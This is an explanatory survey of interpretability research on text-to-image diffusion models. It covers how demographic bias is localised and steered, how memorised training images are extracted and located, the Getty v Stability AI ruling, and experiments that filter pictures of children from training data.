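Activation patching, also called causal tracing, can show which layers carry the information that makes a doctor look male or female. The standard procedure, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes for language models, takes three runs. For an image model, the first run would generate "a photo of a male doctor" and the second "a photo of a female doctor" from the same noise. The third would repeat the first with one layer's output copied from the second.

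If the third picture looks more like the second than the first did, the replaced output carries information about the difference between them. Chen and colleagues, who used this method on Stable Diffusion 3, score each layer $l$ as

$$C(l) = 1 - \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{\,m \leftarrow f},\; x^{f}\big)$$

where $x^f$ is the picture from the female run and $x_l^{\,m \leftarrow f}$ is the patched picture. LPIPS uses a vision network to estimate how different two pictures look. Suppose the original male picture would score 0.60. If patching layer 3 raises the score to 0.75 and patching layer 10 raises it only to 0.61, layer 3 has far more influence.

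The score covers the whole picture, so it may reflect more than gender. If the woman stands in a hospital ward and the man in an office, copying the ward also raises the score. Patching one layer at a time can also miss interactions between layers, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) warns about. For example, if the doctor's gender changes only when two layers are patched together, each will look unimportant by itself.

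### The first causal tracing of Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to trace visual attributes through Stable Diffusion, using a variant of this method. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they added random noise to the vector for an important word, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer followed the prompt. They then restored one layer's activations from a run without the noise and used CLIP to measure whether the picture matched the caption again. They tested objects, artistic styles, colours and actions.

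For all four attributes, only the text encoder's first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, could restore the picture. In the U-Net, each attribute was spread over many layers, and the layers differed between attributes. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored only style, while the cross-attention layer in its middle block restored only actions. To check the text encoder result, the team edited the weights of that encoder's first self-attention layer, which removed styles and objects. The same edit in the other 11 layers didn't work.

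In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found this single location in versions 1.5 and 2.1 but not in XL, which has two text encoders. They also gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers in the U-Net a different prompt from the rest. In version 1.5, two layers were enough to control objects, and another two controlled style. In XL, three of the 70 layers controlled style.

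The 2023 study had found most cross-attention layers unimportant. The two findings are compatible, because restoring a layer's output is a different intervention from changing the prompt it receives. But they show that where a concept appears to be depends on the method used to look for it. Neither study tested gender, age or race. Both mostly traced things named in the prompt, whereas the word "doctor" doesn't specify gender.

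### DiffLens and the features for gender, age and race

Shi and colleagues designed their method, DiffLens, specifically for demographic attributes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features on Stable Diffusion's h-space, using 100,000 generated portraits whose prompts named an occupation and a demographic group. They also trained a small classifier to predict gender, age or race from the same activations. They then used the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to its answer:

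$$S(s_i; x) = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_x\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $s$ holds the feature strengths for picture $x$, $s'$ holds a baseline, such as all zeros, and $F_x$ is the classifier's probability for a group such as "male". The derivative measures how fast that probability rises as feature $i$ gets stronger. The integral averages this rate along the path from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the actual strengths ($\alpha = 1$).

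Suppose there are only two features, short hair with a strength of 2 and moustache with a strength of 1. The baseline is zero for both, and the classifier computes $F = 0.5 + 0.2s_1 + 0.05s_2$. Short hair then gets a score of $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and moustache gets $1 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. The two scores add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.95. In a real classifier the derivative changes along the path, so the formula averages it.

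Shi and colleagues added up each feature's scores over 1,000 pictures per attribute and all denoising steps, then kept the features with the highest totals. They kept 30 for gender in P2. During generation, the software multiplies the strengths of the selected features by a constant and adds only the resulting change to the original activations. The constant was between 1.4 and 1.5 for gender and 5 for Black faces. To balance a set of pictures, the software repeatedly picks a group at random, with equal chances, and strengthens its features. The equal shares therefore come from the random choice, as they did with Li and colleagues' gender vectors.

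The tests on Stable Diffusion used 500 portraits each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The table shows the imbalance, which is the distance between the measured shares and equal shares, and the FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real photographs. Lower is better for both.

| Model and attribute | Imbalance, before and after | FID, before and after |
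|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, gender | 0.564, 0.046 | 120.06, 112.83 |
| Stable Diffusion, age | 0.752, 0.049 | 120.06, 99.17 |
| Stable Diffusion, race | 0.558, 0.401 | 120.06, 119.86 |
| P2, gender | 0.226, 0.002 | 33.38, 31.93 |
| P2, age | 0.592, 0.401 | 33.38, 31.71 |
| P2, race | 0.718, 0.447 | 33.38, 33.47 |

For gender in Stable Diffusion, these figures correspond to a shift from about a 90/10 split to about 53/47. The race imbalance changed much less, and Li and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.175 in the same comparison. Images matched their prompts very slightly less well for all three attributes.

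The lower FID scores don't necessarily mean that individual pictures improved. A set of faces with a wider range of ages may resemble a varied collection of photographs more closely even if each face looks slightly worse. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that quality declines when the edits are strong.

A control on P2 suggests that the attribution scores find relevant features. When the team selected the most active features instead, the gender imbalance rose from 0.226 to 0.303. Some of the features DiffLens found represented visible traits, such as short hair and moustaches. A feature for side-facing poses was associated with both age and gender because such poses often appeared in pictures of older men.

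### FairFlow and the layers of newer models

DiffLens works on h-space, which Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't have, so Chen and colleagues patched every transformer layer in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and in FLUX.1-dev, a model from a different developer. They changed only the image tokens, and only early in generation. In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The peaks were less distinct in Stable Diffusion 3, so they chose six of the highest-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22).

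The team then examined the attention weights to work out what these layers do. In the early layers (0 and 1 in Stable Diffusion 3, 2 in FLUX.1-dev), image positions attend to the whole picture, which the team interpret as laying out its coarse structure. In the middle layers (3 in Stable Diffusion 3, 18 in FLUX.1-dev), image positions attend most to the word for the demographic attribute. In the late layers (19 onwards in Stable Diffusion 3, 54 in FLUX.1-dev), attention spreads across the picture again, apparently to make the rest consistent with the attribute. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev is an exception, with little attention activity, and the team speculate that later layers process its output.

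These roles are less certain than the patching scores because the team inferred them from attention patterns. The prompts also named the attribute. The word "female" may have its greatest effect on the picture in the middle layers, but when a prompt says only "doctor", the gender could arise elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also argue that Stable Diffusion 3 reinforces stereotypes through a feedback loop, since its text and image tokens update each other. With a neutral prompt, the text tokens quickly became more similar to those from a stereotypical prompt than to those from a counter-stereotypical one. When the team steered only the image tokens away from the stereotype, the text tokens shifted away from it too. This shows that the image tokens influence the text tokens, but not that this makes the final pictures more stereotyped. To test that, one could block the text tokens from attending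 to the image tokens and see whether the gender balance improves.

The team's steering method, FairFlow, learns a vector for each selected layer. Training adjusts the vectors so that a run with one demographic prompt resembles a run with another, while keeping the vectors small. The software then adds them to the image tokens early in generation. The team used 30 occupations to develop the method and 100 others to test it, with six pictures per prompt. Their fairness score is 0 if only one group appears and 1 if all groups have equal shares:

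$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |p_i - 1/k|}{2(1 - 1/k)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $k$ is the number of groups. For two groups, the score is twice the share of the rarer one.

| Model and attribute | Fairness, before and after | Match with prompt, before and after | Image quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, gender | 0.113, 0.597 | 0.707, 0.696 | 0.749, 0.739 |
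| Stable Diffusion 3, race | 0.176, 0.656 | 0.707, 0.703 | 0.749, 0.736 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, both | 0.156, 0.494 | 0.707, 0.679 | 0.749, 0.670 |
| FLUX.1-dev, gender | 0.084, 0.600 | 0.712, 0.704 | 0.735, 0.725 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race | 0.164, 0.489 | 0.712, 0.703 | 0.735, 0.728 |
| FLUX.1-dev, both | 0.135, 0.556 | 0.712, 0.687 | 0.735, 0.710 |

In Stable Diffusion 3, the rarer gender's share rose from about 6 to 30 per cent with little loss of image quality, though this is still well short of equal shares. Balancing gender and race together reduced image quality more noticeably. A competing method that adds instructions to the prompt scored slightly higher on gender, at 0.648, but its image quality score dropped to 0.484.

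### Whether an influential layer is where the stereotype arises

A control experiment by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that FairFlow neutralises the formation of bias "at its root". When they put the vectors into randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3, the fairness score for gender still rose from 0.113 to 0.430, about two thirds of the improvement they got with the selected layers. Intervening in the selected layers works better, but gender can be changed from many parts of the network.

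How the team learned the vectors mattered even more. When they simply used the difference between the activations of the two runs as the vectors, the score was 0.090, slightly worse than with no steering.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, locate the choice of gender in the U-Net's self-attention layers. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with phrases such as "a photo of a person", labelled the finished pictures with a classifier, and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer. The probes were generally more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention. Steering after self-attention reduced the gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention reduced it only to 0.365.

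Zaleska and colleagues reason that the prompt contains no word for gender, so the gender must come from the noise. Self-attention would then combine scattered cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent man or woman. This is a plausible account of how one picture gets its gender, and a small experiment in *Debias Anything* (2026) fits it. With version 1.5 and six starting noises, steering towards equal shares of men and women turned two of the male doctors into women, the two already closest to the boundary between the genders. But the account doesn't explain why doctors and nurses have different proportions of men and women, and the text vector for "doctor" can lean male without any word for gender.

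Their study also raises a problem for activation patching, which normally uses prompts that name a gender. They trained probes to tell whether activations came from the prompt "a photo of a man" or from a man appearing without being requested. The probes were right 62 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms in the two cases. The difference seems fairly small, however, since steering directions learned from gendered prompts reduced the imbalance to 0.087 and those learned from prompts that didn't name a gender reduced it to 0.089.

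The studies also disagree about when to intervene. Chen and colleagues intervene early because they expect the early steps to largely settle demographic attributes. *LightFair* uses its corrected text encoder only in the later steps, on the grounds that early steps determine features unrelated to the attribute. Both could be right, since one team worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and the other mainly on version 1.5.

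Chen and colleagues' test of a competing method, FairImagen, gives some evidence of how much the text encoder contributes to the imbalance. FairImagen removes demographic information from the text vectors, yet on Stable Diffusion 3 it raised the gender score only from 0.113 to 0.173. Either it removes the information incompletely, or most of the imbalance in that model arises in the denoiser. *LightFair* gets much better balance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by retraining the text encoder, but a retrained encoder could also be compensating for a bias in the denoiser.

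The evidence suggests that both parts contribute, but nobody has reliably measured how much each one does. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies gender bias in a different type of model, notes that patching measures how the output changes under a controlled replacement and doesn't identify natural causal pathways. A more relevant experiment would patch between "doctor" and "nurse", without naming a gender, and count how many men and women appear in images generated from hundreds of seeds.

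### Labels, prompts and the meaning of a fair result

As in the output audits, these figures describe only perceived gender presentation, a limitation *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also notes. Software assigns the labels, and most studies allow only two. If a classifier relies heavily on hair length, an intervention that lengthens hair will seem to improve the gender balance. Shi and colleagues think similar difficulties in defining and labelling race may partly explain their unstable results.

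The prompts are narrow as well. DiffLens was tested on four occupations and FairFlow on 100, but both used mainly close-up portraits. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* used everyday captions and found that objects not mentioned in the prompt also appeared at different rates for men and women. Those differences could remain even if the faces were balanced.

Researchers also disagree about what the balance should be, and many choose equal shares. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) defines bias as any deviation from an even split between two genders, and the goal in *LightFair* is for every group to appear equally often when the prompt doesn't specify the attribute. This target doesn't require employment statistics or carry a profession's past exclusion of women into new pictures. *LightFair* also aims for pictures of every group to be equally good.

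Equal shares can be an absurd target, though, because they depend on how researchers divide people into groups. Zaleska and colleagues use three age groups and define "young" as under 20, so a perfect score would require a third of the doctors to be children or teenagers. With four racial groups, each would have to make up a quarter of the pictures, whatever its share of any real population.

A second possible target is the makeup of the real workforce. That would suit an illustration meant to show what a profession looks like today, but someone would have to choose the country and year, and most nurses would probably still be women. A third target requires only that the model not exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. A model trained on captioned pictures in which 80 per cent of doctors are men could meet this target by drawing men as 80 per cent of its doctors.

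A target may also suit only some prompts. Chen and colleagues note that Google paused Gemini's generation of people after a backlash over historically inaccurate pictures. They suggest adjusting the steering strength to diversify images for open prompts while respecting factual or descriptive ones, but someone still has to decide which prompts are open. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* reports gender differences without treating all of them as harmful. It argues that an association between women and dresses may be acceptable, while one between women and kitchens might not be.

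Interpretability methods can't resolve this disagreement, since they can produce almost any split. Shi and colleagues used DiffLens to reverse P2's ratio of three men to seven women, and they could make nearly everyone male or nearly everyone female by turning the same features up further.

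## Memorised training images and real people

Besides general patterns such as stereotypes, Stable Diffusion can reproduce individual photographs from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. A verbatim copy matches almost all of a training image, whereas a template copy matches only part of it. For example, a furnished room may stay the same while the painting on the wall changes.

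### How a denoiser comes to reproduce one picture

The training formula rewards accurate noise predictions, and copying can be the most accurate way to predict noise. Anyone who knows the noise in a latent can subtract it and get the finished latent, so an estimate of one is also an estimate of the other. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training latents:

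$$\hat{x}(z_t, y) = \sum_i p(x_i \mid z_t, y)\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a training latent, and $p(x_i \mid z_t, y)$ is the probability that the noisy latent $z_t$ was made by adding noise to $x_i$, given the caption $y$. At the start of generation the latent is almost pure noise, so these probabilities depend mostly on the caption. Thousands of pictures might fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and their average is a blur that later steps can sharpen in many ways. If only one picture has a given caption, its probability is close to 1 and the best estimate is that picture.

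Duplicates have a similar effect. If a caption appears 99 times with one picture and once with another, the first picture gets 99 per cent of the weight. The network also trains more often on a duplicated picture, which matters because a real network can't reach the ideal estimate for every training picture.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out mathematically how this leads to a finished copy, on the assumption that the network's predictions are ideal. If its error on one picture and caption is small enough, its first estimate with the prompt is already close to that picture. The estimate without the prompt is close to $\mu$, the average of all training latents. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two, which gives approximately

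$$\mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

where $x^*$ is the memorised latent and $g$ is the strength of guidance. Suppose $g$ is 7.5, a common setting, and one of the latent's numbers is 0.2 on average but 0.6 in the memorised picture. The guided estimate for that number is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.4 = 3.2$, a strong push towards the memorised picture. The next step starts from a latent that already leans that way, so even the prediction without the prompt moves towards the picture. Once both predictions match it, guidance has no difference left to exaggerate, and the sampler outputs the copy.

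Experiments also suggest that captions contribute about as much as duplicates to the copying of training images. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, summarise work by Somepalli and colleagues, who found that duplicates alone didn't explain copying, which was common in models that take a prompt and much rarer in models that don't.

### The 2023 extraction study

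*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which later papers usually cite as Carlini et al., was the first large demonstration. The team expected duplicated pictures to be the easiest to recover, so they used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the 160 million training pictures and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones as prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 500 pictures for each caption, or 175 million in all.

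Different seeds normally produce different pictures, so the team looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. They divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged two pictures by their least similar pair of tiles, because many unrelated pictures were alike only in their grey backgrounds.

They then compared the candidates with the training data. A picture $a$ counted as a copy of a training picture $b$ if the distance

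$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

was at most 0.15, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the number of values. If every value differed by 0.1, the distance would be 0.1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

Ninety-four pictures met this definition, roughly one for every 3,700 captions. When the team checked the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye, the total rose to 109. One was a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost exactly from her name. Of the recovered pictures, 58 per cent mainly showed a recognisable person, and 35 per cent carried an explicit copyright restriction.

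The rate for ordinary training pictures is probably much lower, because the team chose the most duplicated ones. Most of the pictures they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. (The abuse images confirmed in one segment of LAION-5B had far fewer duplicates.) The team also tried the 10,000 most unusual training pictures and recovered none. But the method finds only copies that the chosen captions trigger, so 109 is a minimum.

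Google's larger Imagen model was more prone to copying than Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures they tried. They also recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which had appeared only once in the training data, so a model can memorise a picture even if it has no duplicates. They attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

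Sharma and Martiniani later recovered copies of training images from version 1.4 without using captions. They partly covered a picture with noise, had the model denoise it, and repeated this thousands of times. In one run of 10,000 cycles, the picture turned into a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for more than 2,000 cycles, although each cycle destroyed nearly all of the picture. Online shops use this room as a template to display different artworks, and Somepalli and colleagues had already traced it to duplicated training images. Since the sampler received neither a caption nor a picture of the room, the layout must have come from the model's weights.

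### What researchers have measured on newer versions

Later studies mostly measure copying with SSCD, a network that compares two pictures and gives a score near 1 if one copies the other. A score above 0.7 usually counts as a copy. Many of these studies use 500 captions that Webster (2023) published with *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. Kim and No (2026) report in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that only 86 of these captions reliably produce a near-identical copy of a training picture, whatever the seed.

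Version 2 copies its training images less than version 1 does. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched version 2 and found no properly memorised captions, but other researchers have since collected 219 for version 2.0. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests only template copies on that version, on the grounds that verbatim copies are much rarer in models trained on data without duplicates.

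Kim and No are sceptical that removing duplicates is the main reason. The text encoder always processes 77 tokens, and version 1 fills the unused places in a short prompt by repeating its end-of-text marker. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole caption in the vector for that marker, so the denoiser receives dozens of near-copies of the same summary. When Kim and No set the vectors for these repeated markers to zero in version 1.4, the average SSCD score between the new picture and the original output fell to 0.07. When they instead removed the vectors for the caption's actual words, the score was still 0.42. Filling the unused places with exclamation marks reduced it to 0.14.

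This shows that the repeated markers help trigger copying in version 1.4. Kim and No also conclude that version 2.1 makes almost no exact copies mainly because it lacks these markers. That is harder to establish, because the developers changed the text encoder, the padding and the training data together. Separating the causes would require training two models that differ only in the padding.

There is much less evidence on the later versions. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that few verified examples exist for XL, so its experiments use a copy of XL that the researchers deliberately trained to memorise 51 pictures. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried the 500 old captions on Stable Diffusion 3. Only 32 scored above 0.30, a much looser threshold than 0.7, and those 32 averaged 0.34. Version 3 therefore seems not to reproduce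 most of the old copies, but it trained on different data and may have memorised pictures that nobody has looked for. None of these studies tests version 3.5.

### Where the copies are

Version 1's denoiser receives the prompt only through cross-attention, so Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for the cause of copying in those layers. Their method, NeMo, examines the neurons that compute the values $V$ in the first half and middle of the U-Net. For each memorised caption, it scores how unusual a neuron's activation is:

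$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $a$ is the neuron's average absolute activation for the caption, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary captions. A neuron with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 6 if its activation reached 2.2. The software switches off the most unusual neurons, and then less unusual ones, until different seeds no longer produce similar results at the first denoising step. It then turns neurons back on, keeping off only those whose return would restore the copying.

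In version 1.4, this left a median of 4 neurons for verbatim copies and 21 for template copies. Switching off the neurons for verbatim copies lowered the typical SSCD score between the output and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 per cent of the verbatim captions.

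The experiment by Hintersdorf and colleagues supports their claim that these neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out, but not their stronger claim that the neurons are responsible for memorising the pictures.

Lian and colleagues looked at whole attention heads instead. They compared each head's attention weights with and without the prompt:

$$S = 1 - \cos(A^c, A^u)$$

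$A^c$ is the head's attention map with the prompt and $A^u$ is its map without it, so a high score means the prompt changes the map a lot. With memorised captions, a few heads in the first four of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers scored far above the rest. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced copying. Weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had little effect.

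The team then removed only the part of the selected heads' output that depended on the prompt. In the first four layers of version 1.4, this reduced the average SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.16 and the prompt-matching score from 0.30 to 0.26. Doing the same in the other 12 layers reduced SSCD to 0.22 but lowered the prompt-matching score to 0.19. The early layers are therefore the better place to intervene, though the later ones also contribute to memorisation.

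The selected heads contain 61.4 per cent of the neurons that NeMo identified, or 77.1 per cent counting only the first four layers. Lian and colleagues do not report the overlap expected by chance. Version 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so if they selected their usual three, randomly chosen heads would contain about 37.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers. The actual overlap is well above that, which suggests that both methods detect the same unusually strong response to the caption.

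*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that such a response shows where a picture is stored. The team, which includes everyone who developed NeMo, disabled the neurons or weights that two localisation methods had identified. They then adjusted the text vectors directly, rather than typing a caption, to see whether any input could still make the model reproduce the picture. The table gives the share of verbatim memorised pictures that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

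| Localisation method | Version 1.4, original captions | Version 1.4, adjusted vectors | Version 2.0, original captions | Version 2.0, adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20 per cent | 99 per cent | 6 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Wanda | 0 per cent | 72 per cent | 0 per cent | 53 per cent |

Most of the detail in the memorised pictures must still have been in the weights rather than in the adjusted vectors. In version 1.4 the vectors contain $77 \times 768 = 59{,}136$ numbers, more than the 16,384 in the latent, so they might have supplied the picture themselves. To test this, the team made the same limited number of adjustments for training pictures that the model had not memorised, and at most 2 per cent of those were reproduced. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary picture took at least ten times as many adjustments.

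Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation isn't local at all. Starting from 100 random sets of text vectors, they found a trigger for the same picture each time, and the triggers were as scattered as the starting points. Activations also varied about as much between different triggers for one picture as between captions of different pictures. This is weaker evidence in the layers NeMo examines, because those layers compute their values directly from the text vectors, so different vectors naturally give different values. But the team saw similar variation in the rest of the U-Net, and the localisation methods selected different weights for different triggers.

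Most of the apparent conflict disappears if NeMo and the attention-head study found where a caption triggers a copy, while *Finding Dori* tested whether the picture remains in the model after blocking that trigger. A few neurons or heads can be the usual route from a caption to a picture without storing the picture. The yellow-chair room fits this explanation because it appeared without a caption. Lian and colleagues measured their method's success with the original captions, so their results don't show that suppressing the heads would also block adjusted vectors.

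What remains unsettled is how widely the weights spread a single picture. When Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all the weights to resist adjusted vectors, only 2 per cent of the pictures in version 1.4 were still recoverable, while training a LoRA for the same purpose failed. That suggests the information is widespread, but it doesn't rule out a small set of weights that nobody has found. (Papers on "local memorisation" may mean something else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, use the phrase for copying confined to one region of a picture.)

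### Likenesses and artists' styles

Stable Diffusion can draw a famous person without copying any photograph of them. Nasr and colleagues got a fully recognisable picture from the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama". Its distance from each of the nearest training images was above 0.3, twice their limit for a copy. The model had presumably learned his face from many photographs. The researchers did not count the picture as a copy, but pointed out that new pictures of a recognisable person can also violate privacy.

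When the seed changes, a learned likeness can appear in new poses and settings, whereas a memorised photograph comes out as the same picture. Kim and No measured this with LPIPS, the estimate of visual difference used in the tracing studies. For memorised captions, pictures from different seeds differed by only 0.04, which rose to 0.67 after they blocked the copying.

An artist's style is also a pattern across many works, so the earlier studies that linked generated paintings to artists' names, or located layers that control style, don't show that the model memorised any particular painting. Copyright generally protects individual works rather than styles, though a living artist may still lose commissions to imitations of her style.

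Removing a concept doesn't reliably remove a memorised picture either. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied two concept-erasure methods to memorised pictures. Using adjusted vectors, they could still recover 97 per cent of the pictures after one method and 98 per cent after the other. Conversely, a developer could remove one portrait of a celebrity and leave the model able to draw her.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

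In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on whether Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy of photographs it trained on. Getty Images had accused Stability AI of taking 12 million images from its website, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. The court did not decide whether the training itself infringed copyright. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped that claim after witnesses testified that the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty also dropped a claim about the generated pictures because, it said, Stability AI had agreed to block the relevant prompts.

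The remaining copyright claim concerned secondary infringement, which includes importing infringing copies. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued the weights counted as such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its rights. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an "article" for this purpose, but rejected the claim because the model doesn't "store or reproduce any Copyright Works". According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*, she reasoned that exposure to copies during training had altered the weights, but that they held learned patterns and features and never the works' visual information. Getty won only a limited trademark claim, over watermarks that appeared in some generated pictures.

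In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that an infringing copy needn't contain an actual copy. The judge refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trademarks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of language models. In GEMA v OpenAI, it held that the weights of OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce. The facts were different, since the Munich case concerned specific lyrics that the models had demonstrably memorised.

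The judge's description of Stable Diffusion is reasonable for nearly all of its training pictures. Version 1.4 has about 890 million weights, or between five and six for each of the 160 million pictures that Nasr and colleagues counted, so it can't hold a detailed copy of every one. But the description fits the extracted pictures poorly. A short caption can't specify a photograph almost pixel for pixel, so the weights must supply most of the detail. Nasr and colleagues leave open whether that makes the weights a copy in law.

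### Whether this is harm beyond the images

An extracted photograph reveals data about a real person, unlike an invented picture of a nude or a doctor. But the data comes from an image, so extraction doesn't meet the stricter test of revealing something about a person through the weights or activations alone.

The pictures in the 2023 study were already public, which limits the damage in those cases, but a picture may be made public without the consent of the person in it. Nasr and colleagues note that LAION contains medical photographs of patients that someone released by mistake. If a model memorised such a photograph, deleting it from the web would not remove it from copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

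The same study comes closest to meeting the stricter test with 16 small diffusion models that the team trained, each on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. By comparing the models' errors on a picture, they identified more than 70 per cent of a model's training pictures while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others. This shows that training pictures can be identified even when a diffusion model doesn't reproduce them, but training enough comparison models to do this for Stable Diffusion would be extremely expensive.

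In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lian and colleagues used their attention-head scores to distinguish memorised captions from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.984. They detected 78 per cent of the memorised captions at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An observer can therefore tell from the activations that a caption probably triggers a memorised image. But the memorised captions were extreme cases already known to researchers, and the ordinary ones came from other sources. None of these studies compares photographs of a person in Stable Diffusion's training data with similar photographs of people who were not in it, so the stricter test has not been met for this model.

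## Removing a concept from the training data or the weights

When Kowalczuk and colleagues disabled the weights that seemed to hold a memorised photograph, other inputs could still make the model produce it. Researchers have run similar experiments on whole concepts, such as children, violence or a celebrity's face. Leaving out a set of training pictures should remove a concept if it came only from those pictures, and changing the weights in one place should remove it if it was stored only there. Most attempts have made the concept harder to produce without removing it, for reasons that differ between data and weights.

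### The filter for Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which version 2 models still produced sexually explicit pictures. The link between Japan and nudity also remained in version 2.0, though it was weaker.

The training data may still have mattered. The detector may have missed many pictures, and version 2.1 had further training with a much looser filter. If Stability AI followed the standard practice of training only the denoiser, the filter also had no effect on what the text encoder had already learned. Measuring the filter's effect would require two models that differ only in the filter, but versions 1 and 2 also have different text encoders.

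### Models trained without most pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues trained such pairs. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content, and several large AI companies have pledged to do so, but nobody had tested whether this works. The team couldn't lawfully test for abuse material, so they measured how easily a model could draw a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses change how a person looks, and a model can learn about them from pictures of adults.

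Researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best combined a model that answers questions about images with a long list of words for children. In a sample from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, it caught 93.9 per cent of the pictures with children. It also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children, so a developer who used it would discard many harmless pictures. On LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures with faces, it caught 87.3 per cent of the pictures with children. A slightly better method for that collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run.

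The team then trained models with version 1's design on each collection, with and without the filter. Both models in a pair had the same initial denoiser weights, order of training pictures and random noise. People rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. From the share of successes $r$, the team calculated the smallest number of attempts $n$ that would give at least a 95 per cent chance of one success:

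$$1 - (1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age, without and with the filter | 7.6, 15.0 years | 7.4, 15.4 years |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22 to 24 per cent. In the CC3M experiment, pictures of children made up about 0.6 per cent of the filtered data, so such a small share may be enough for a model to learn the concept.

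The people in the filtered model's pictures looked 15 on average, so some of the successes may have been young-looking adults, whom the model could have learned to draw without any pictures of children. The number of attempts therefore understates how much the filter did to remove young children. But further training on pictures of children undid most of the filter's effect. The number of attempts returned to the unfiltered model's level on LAION-Face and to one more than that on CC3M, and the people in the pictures looked only about three years older than the unfiltered model's.

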